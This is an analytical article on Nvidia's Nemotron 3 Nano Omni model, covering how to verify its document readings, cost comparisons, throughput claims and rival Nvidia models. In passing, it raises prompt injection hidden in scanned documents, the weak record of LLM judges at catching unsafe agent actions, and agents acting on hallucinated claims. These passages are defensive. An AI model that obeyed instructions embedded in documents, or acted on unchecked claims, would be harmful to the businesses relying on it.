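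The model card's safety section is mainly about harmful content. One test covers 13 categories, and Nvidia required an overall score of at least 95%, with no failures involving sexual content about minors. The card names several other tests and mentions training for "security improvements", but it gives no results for them and does not discuss hidden instructions. The technical report gives Omni a perfect score on AdvBench, the part of a voice benchmark that covers harmful requests, but refusing a user's harmful request is a different skill from ignoring an instruction in a scanned invoice.

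Nvidia has done more relevant work on whole agents. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) argue that safety depends on how models, tools and data interact, and that problems can compound as they move through a system. They released 10,796 records of an Nvidia research assistant's runs, including attacks with and without defences. The work predates Omni, but a company could use the same approach by placing test attacks in its own documents and tracing them to the planner.

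### Testing on the company's own files

Nvidia's model card advises testing both the model and the complete system with data from the intended use. A company could take a few hundred real files, have people record the correct values, and compare these with Omni's answers and the planner's decisions. The test should include bad scans and questions whose correct answer is "not visible".

*Seeing is Believing?* (2025) reports that, on damaged files, Qwen2.5-VL-7B sometimes output values that were not in the image and GPT-4o had trouble reading partly covered text. The paper attributes these errors partly to a lack of degraded documents in the training data.

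A company should score each important field as right or wrong, because one wrong digit in an account number barely changes an average character-accuracy score. If 300 independently chosen fields contain no errors, the company can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. Checking ten fields from each of 30 files would give much weaker evidence, because errors cluster within files.

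### A second reading by another model

A company can have two models read the same field and ask a person to decide when they disagree. *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) tested this on French medical directories from 1887 to 1906. The models agreed on more than 85% of 13,595 fields, and the system accepted those matching readings automatically. A smaller test on one page reduced the word error rate to 0.3% by using two such pairs of models, human review and a final check.

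Yi's method assumes that the models make independent errors. With error rates of 8.7% and 4.4%, both would then be wrong less than 0.4% of the time. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two related Llama models gave the same answer in 97% of the cases where both were wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more errors.

Adding more models does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The questions were multiple choice, so models could agree on a wrong answer more easily than on a wrong invoice number. But two models could still both misread a smudged 3 as an 8.

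Agreement between models is still a better signal than a model's assessment of a reading. *Consensus Entropy* (2025) compared the two methods for finding text-recognition errors, and agreement scored 42.1% higher on F1, a measure that rewards finding errors without raising false alarms.

The second model should have as little in common with Omni as possible. Qwen is a questionable choice because Nvidia used Qwen models to make much of Omni's training data. A conventional text-recognition program would be more independent. Yi found such programs too noisy for old directories, but they may work well on clean modern invoices. Yi also recommends having a person check a random sample of the fields on which the two models agree, which would reveal mistakes they share.

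### Page and time references

Omni can get a page number wrong, so the software should open the page it cites and confirm that the value is there.

*Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) tested a strict form of this idea. Its system does not accept the model's own text as evidence. Separate programs check facts such as a field's value or a button's position, and a fixed rule then allows the action, asks for confirmation or blocks it. In an audit of 500 tasks, when the agent had no checks, every unsupported claim that mattered to an action led to an unsafe action. Safety instructions in the prompt reduced that share to 49.6%, and the separate checks reduced it to zero.

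The 100% figure is unsurprising, since nothing checked the claim before the system acted on it. The comparison with prompting suggests that telling a planner to be careful is a poor substitute for checking the source. The checks can also be too strict. When the team used real programs to read the evidence, errors made the system's decisions more cautious 117 times, but never more permissive.

According to the model card, Omni does not support timestamps that link sound and video, so the software should keep its own record of when each frame occurred instead of relying on Omni for the time.

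References do little to reveal what the model left out. It can cite page 31 correctly and still miss an amendment on page 88, so the company should search for amendments separately or ask a second model to look for them.

### Sending the original image to the planner

If the planner accepts images, the software can send it the page when the readings differ, a value is missing or the numbers don't add up. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o usually did better with the original image than with a smaller model's text. The results from Yu, Xu and colleagues also support passing on visual evidence.

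This check doesn't work with Super or Ultra, which accept only text. It also exposes the planner to any instructions in the image and may send private material to a cloud provider. Cropping the image to the disputed field reduces both risks, but the planner may need the rest of the page to interpret that field.

### Human approval before costly actions

A person should approve actions that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as a large payment or a change to a supplier's bank details. Another model is a poor substitute for human approval. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, five versions of a GPT-5.4 judge let through 79% to 99% of unsafe actions.

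Human reviewers also make mistakes. One of Yi's reviewers accidentally left every field of an entry blank, and Seip and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them without looking. Yi also cites research showing that reviewers tend to defer to a model's suggestion. The approval screen should therefore show the original page beside Omni's value and any conflicting reading. The company should ask for approval only on decisions that justify the reviewer's time.

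## When is a separate perception model worth having?

Omni is most useful when a company needs only a short answer from each of a huge number of pages or recordings, or when its planner accepts only text. It also lets a company keep the original files on site while a cloud model plans. The case for it has weakened since April because Nvidia now offers an open model that both reads documents and plans, and another that specialises in speech.

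### Four ways to build the agent

Suppose a company wants an agent to check supplier invoices and decide which to pay. A cloud model could read each page and make the decision itself. Omni could read the page and send a few lines of text to a cloud planner. Specialist document and speech models could do the reading instead. Or the company could run one open model, such as Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, for the whole job.

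| | Cloud model alone | Cloud planner with Omni | Specialists with a planner | Super VL alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Images at the planner's price | Images at Omni's price | Lowest for plain text | A larger server |
| Delay | One call | Two calls in turn | Two or more calls, some in parallel | One call |
| Accuracy | No handover | Planner lacks what Omni omits | Links between sound and picture may go missing | No handover, but no audio |
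| Privacy | Originals leave the company | Text leaves | Text leaves if the planner is in the cloud | Everything can stay on site |
| Upkeep | Prompts and tests | Omni's setup as well | Several models | One large model |

Benchmark scores cover only one row of this table. Campus Technology's *Nvidia Releases Nemotron 3.5 Lightning Open AI Model* (2026) notes that buyers may also have to compare delay, infrastructure, customisation and the number of calls an agent makes.

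The delay Omni adds depends on how busy its processor is. A 150-token reply takes about 0.3 seconds at 500 tokens per second, the speed Omni reaches with a single user on a B200. If enough users share the processor to slow each one to 50 tokens per second, the same reply takes three seconds. Sharing the processor therefore lowers the cost of each answer but lengthens the wait, which matters more during a customer's phone call than when processing invoices overnight.

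Omni is sometimes more accurate than a closed model. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* reports that it scored higher than Alibaba's closed Qwen3.5-Omni Flash on long documents (57.5 against 53.6 on MMLongBench-Doc), but lower on college-level questions with images (70.8 against 76.9 on MMMU) and on video (72.2 against 77.0 on VideoMME). Companies can buy stronger cloud models than Flash, though, and these scores are for each model working alone. A planner that relies on Omni's text can do worse than one that sees the page directly, as GPT-4o did on three of four tests in the study by Huang and colleagues.

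The privacy benefit is only partial when the planner is in the cloud, since the provider still receives whatever text the planner needs for its decision. A hospital that can't send out a patient's diagnosis in any form would have to run the planner locally too.

### The cost of a million pages

For example, a company might process a million invoice pages a month. At 1024 by 1536 pixels, each page is 1,536 tokens. The planner also needs 200 tokens of instructions per page and writes a 100-token decision. If Omni reads the page, it receives the image and a 100-token request, and returns 150 tokens of text.

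One reseller lists hosted Omni at $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. Cloud model prices vary widely, so this example assumes $3 per million for input and $15 for output. It also assumes that both models convert a page into the same number of tokens, although providers count images differently.

| Monthly cost | Cloud model alone | Cloud planner with Omni |
|---|---|---|
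| Cloud input | $5,208 | $1,050 |
| Cloud output | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Hosted Omni | – | $112 |
| Total | $6,708 | $2,662 |

Omni reduces the bill by 60%, or about 0.4 cents a page. Almost all of the saving comes from replacing 1,536 image tokens with 150 text tokens at the planner's price, so longer replies from Omni reduce the saving. If Omni transcribed every page in full, at about 700 tokens each, the bill would rise to $4,422 and the saving would fall to 34%.

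Some pages will also need to go to the cloud model because of a bad scan or a missing total. If one page in ten did, the company would pay about $671 more, but the split would still cost half as much as using the cloud model for everything.

Errors could easily cost more than that. If correcting a wrong payment took $5 of an employee's time, the split would lose money if it caused more than one additional error in roughly 1,200 pages. No published test shows whether Omni with a planner would stay under that limit, so a company should measure the difference in errors on its own invoices before it looks at token prices.

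The saving also depends on the cloud model's price. With a cheap model at $1 per million input tokens, Omni would save about $1,270 a month, and at around eight cents it would save nothing. Discounts for batch processing or repeated input would also reduce the saving. Omni makes the most sense alongside an expensive planner, and companies that already send routine pages to a cheap cloud model have much less to gain.

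### When a processor pays for itself

A company that runs Omni itself pays a fixed amount each month instead of a price per token. The break-even volume is that fixed amount divided by the saving on each page:

pages per month = fixed monthly cost ÷ (1,386 × cloud price per input token)

Using 150 text tokens instead of 1,536 image tokens saves 1,386 tokens a page, or about 0.416 cents at $3 per million tokens.

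Suppose the company can rent a B200 for $5 an hour, or $3,650 for a month of 730 hours. It could instead buy a smaller server for $36,000. Spread over three years, and with $500 a month for power and hosting, that server would cost $1,500 a month. These prices are assumed, and the results would change in proportion to them.

| Compared with | Rented B200 | Owned server |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud model alone, $1 per million | 2.6 million pages | 1.1 million pages |
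| Cloud model alone, $3 per million | 880,000 pages | 360,000 pages |
| Cloud model alone, $5 per million | 530,000 pages | 220,000 pages |
| Hosted Omni with the same planner | 33 million pages | 13 million pages |

At $3 per million, a rented B200 becomes cheaper than using the cloud model alone at 880,000 pages a month, or about 40,000 per working day. Few companies have that many invoices, though a bank or an insurer might. These figures exclude staff costs, and spending $3,000 a month on an engineer's time to look after the server would raise the break-even volume to 1.6 million pages.

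Hosted Omni is much harder to beat. The rented processor would have to process 33 million pages a month to match it on cost, which it probably could. In Nvidia's tests, a B200 at full load produced 5,000 output tokens per second on 32-page requests with 8,000-token replies. That is 20 pages a second, or about 52 million a month if it runs nonstop. A company with 880,000 pages a month would use less than 2% of that capacity.

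So cost alone is a poor reason for most companies to run their own copy, and privacy is a better one. A company that can't send its invoices to a hosting provider has to compare the server with whatever else it could run on site, rather than with the low hosted price.

### What the ninefold claim measures

None of these savings depends on Nvidia's headline claim that Omni has nine times the throughput of other open omni models. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni*, that figure comes from Nvidia's own comparison with Qwen3-Omni under these conditions:

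- Each model ran on one B200 processor.
- Each request had a video of 512 frames at 512 by 512 pixels, with 50 tokens of text.
- Each reply was 8,000 tokens long.
- Each user received 50 output tokens per second.
- Omni used the 4-bit NVFP4 format, while Qwen3-Omni used an 8-bit format.

Throughput here means the output tokens the processor produces for all users together. At a fixed speed per user, nine times the throughput lets the processor serve about nine times as many users at once. A user with the processor to themselves would get a smaller improvement, between 2.4 and 2.9 times. On the 32-page requests, the advantage in total throughput was 7.5 times.

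The models' different number formats make it hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from Omni's design. In Nvidia's test of Omni on single images, the 4-bit NVFP4 version had 7.5 times the throughput of the 16-bit version. An 8-bit version would presumably fall in between, so a test with both models in 4 bits might show an advantage much smaller than nine times. Nvidia also set Omni to drop half its video tokens.

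At 50 tokens per second, an 8,000-token reply takes 160 seconds to arrive, far longer than a planner would wait for an invoice total.

More importantly, the comparison doesn't include a cloud model. A cloud provider's price per token depends on the provider's hardware, margin and discounts as well as the model's efficiency. Throughput also doesn't measure how many calls an agent needs or how often it gets the answer wrong.

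The ninefold figure matters little in deciding whether to use a small model at all. In the invoice example, if hosted Omni cost nine times as much, the company would pay about $1,006 for it instead of $112. The total would be $3,556, still 47% below the cost of using the cloud model alone. A ninefold difference could, however, decide which small model a company picks for an enormous video library.

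### The case for one model that reads and plans

The main open alternative is Super VL, which would avoid a handover between models. In the invoice example, Super VL could read the total, detect a handwritten correction and check it against the purchase order in one request. A text-only planner would receive the correction only if Omni included it in its output.

Super VL is also better at reading charts. According to IT之家's *英伟达发布 1200 亿参数大模型 Nemotron 3.5 Super VL*, its score on CharXiv's reasoning questions rises from 80.8% to 84% when it can run Python code. Mynavi News' *NVIDIA、AIモデル「Nemotron 3.5」シリーズを拡充* (2026) puts its context window at up to a million tokens, nearly four times Omni's, so it can also take longer files.

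Omni may not even be faster than Super VL. Nvidia reports more than 600 output tokens per second for Super VL on Baseten's hosted service, compared with about 500 for Omni on a single B200. The tests used different setups, so they don't prove that Super VL is faster, but a company can't assume that the smaller model will answer sooner.

Omni still needs less computation per page than Super VL. It can be paired with a planner, the text-only Nemotron 3 Super, which has the same 12 billion active parameters as Super VL. Multiplying each model's tokens by its active parameters gives a rough estimate that the pair needs about half as much computation as Super VL for one invoice page. The reduction is much smaller than the difference in size between Omni and Super VL suggests, because the planner still has to process the text and write the decision. The company also has to keep two models in memory.

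Some companies already use Super VL for work that Nvidia might have given to Omni in April. IT之家 reports that Ramp, which makes software for managing company spending, is customising it to turn pictures of receipts into JSON with the merchant, date and payment details. Ramp expects up to 50% more throughput and 90% less delay. Scale AI, which prepares data for AI developers, customised the model for an agent that handles supplier credit at the media company Skydance, with a projected 97.5% cut in running costs. Without details of the systems being replaced, these forecasts can't show that Super VL beats Omni with a planner.

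There is now also a version for smaller machines, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B, which takes text, images and video. It fits in 24 GB of memory because it stores its parameters in about two bits each. Omni's smallest version takes up 21 GB. A company with a high-end gaming card can therefore choose between Omni, which only reads for a planner, and Bolt, which Nvidia built to run the agent. Storing parameters in so few bits can reduce accuracy, so Bolt needs testing, especially on small print.

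Neither Super VL nor Bolt can fully replace Omni, because Nvidia does not list audio among their inputs. Super VL accepts video, but a company shouldn't expect it to use the soundtrack. A company that added a speech model for its support calls would have two models, the same number as with Omni and a planner, but sound and picture would go to separate models, an arrangement Nvidia criticised in April.

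### Specialist models have improved too

Nvidia released a separate speech model, Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, on 28 October. Dotson (2026), in *Nvidia releases all-in-one adaptable Nemotron 3.5 audio transcription and translation model*, describes it as an open model that transcribes and translates 40 languages, labels up to eight speakers and answers questions about a recording. Omni supports only English and can't identify speakers.

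Transcribe is a specialist model, but it has 30 billion parameters and uses 4 billion of them for each token, slightly more than Omni. Nvidia says a compressed version can process 100 hours of audio in under three minutes on a single Nvidia server processor. A company that reviews calls in several languages would have little reason to choose Omni instead, unless its agent also has to interpret what was on the screen.

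A retrained version of Transcribe had a word error rate of 11.8% on Eka Care's benchmark of Indian medical speech. Dotson also gives rates of 30.8% for the original model and 20.8% with careful prompting, probably on the same test. Even the retrained version makes an error every eight or nine words, which is too many for a prescription without a doctor's check. But Nvidia has published a result for this kind of speech with Transcribe, and none with Omni.

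Specialist models for documents and simple transcription can be far smaller than Omni. Nvidia's *LLM Info* (2026), an overview of the Nemotron family, lists Nemotron Parse 2.0, a 0.9-billion-parameter model that extracts text and tables from a page with their positions. It also lists a 0.6-billion-parameter speech recogniser that covers 35 languages and responds in under a tenth of a second. Together, the two models have about a twentieth of Omni's parameters.

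A company whose invoices all contain clean printed tables should try Parse first. The planner can work out the answer from the extracted text, and Parse records where that text appears, which makes it easy to check a number against the page. Omni is better when the answer depends on something text can't easily convey, such as which line of a chart rises fastest or what a speaker was pointing at.

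Maintaining several specialist models takes work, since each needs its own updates and tests, but a company can replace one without touching the others. An Omni user who wants better Hindi transcription has to retrain the same model that reads invoices, and may find, as Stockmark did, that another skill gets worse.

### Omni has no announced successor

In August, Nvidia's family overview still listed Omni as the family's only general multimodal model. It reported 8 million calls to Omni over 30 days on Nvidia's hosted service, compared with 65 million for Super. Mynavi News's October list of the main Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models included no new Omni.

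Nvidia describes the coming Nemotron 4 family as "multimodal", with Ultra and Lightning models to follow Super. It has not named an Omni model in the family or said whether the new models will accept audio. The strongest reason to pair Ultra with Omni is that the current Ultra accepts only text, and that reason will no longer apply if the new Ultra gains vision.

H Company, whose main products have moved away from Omni, is among the partners contributing to Nemotron 4. Nvidia promises up to five times the throughput for Nemotron 4 Super, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* points out that nobody can check Nvidia's claims about the models until they are released.

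Nvidia is still dividing work between models. Later in December it plans to release Nemotron 3.5 Decision, an 8-billion-parameter model that chooses from a fixed set of options. It could sort incoming documents, select a tool or decide when a larger model or a person should take over, a job that overlaps with the Switchyard router. Nvidia is therefore splitting work by difficulty in one product while combining reading and planning in another. Companies that build around Omni should use plain text or JSON for the handover so that they can swap Omni for another model later.

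### Nvidia's interest in open models

Nvidia makes its money from processors, so it can give Omni away as an open model and still earn when companies rent or buy Nvidia hardware to run it. The Next Web called Omni the AI infrastructure company's most aggressive move yet into the market for AI itself.

The Indian Express' *Nvidia launches Nemotron 3 Super* noted in March that some of Nvidia's biggest customers were developing their own chips to rely less on the company. When a business moves its document reading from one of those customers' cloud services to a local Nvidia server, Nvidia gains a sale it might otherwise have lost.

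Tom's Hardware gives the most direct independent account of Nvidia's motive. It links the December announcements to tighter export controls and falling rental prices for AI processors in some regions, and argues that Nvidia wants everyone to run models locally instead. If the open models succeed, Nvidia's hardware and its CUDA programming software will stay at the centre of the industry. This is a journalist's analysis, without internal evidence of Nvidia's reasons.

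Nvidia vice president Kari Briski explained the company's strategy differently in December, saying that open models let developers build with their own data and adapt the technology to their needs. According to UA.News' *Nvidia unveils open AI models for coding and agents*, which summarises a CNBC report, Briski also called open models a long-term commitment. Its overview of the family relies on the familiar argument that using cheap models for an agent's routine calls saves money.

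Both explanations can be true. Zefr gains control from open weights, and Nvidia gains a customer for its H100s. The conflict of interest matters most when a company decides how to run the model, because Nvidia's partners charge for a processor even when it is idle. At 880,000 pages a month, the rented B200 in the invoice example would be idle more than 98% of the time. A company without strict privacy rules would do better to start by testing hosted Omni on a few thousand of its own pages, and to rent a processor only if the results and the volume justify it.
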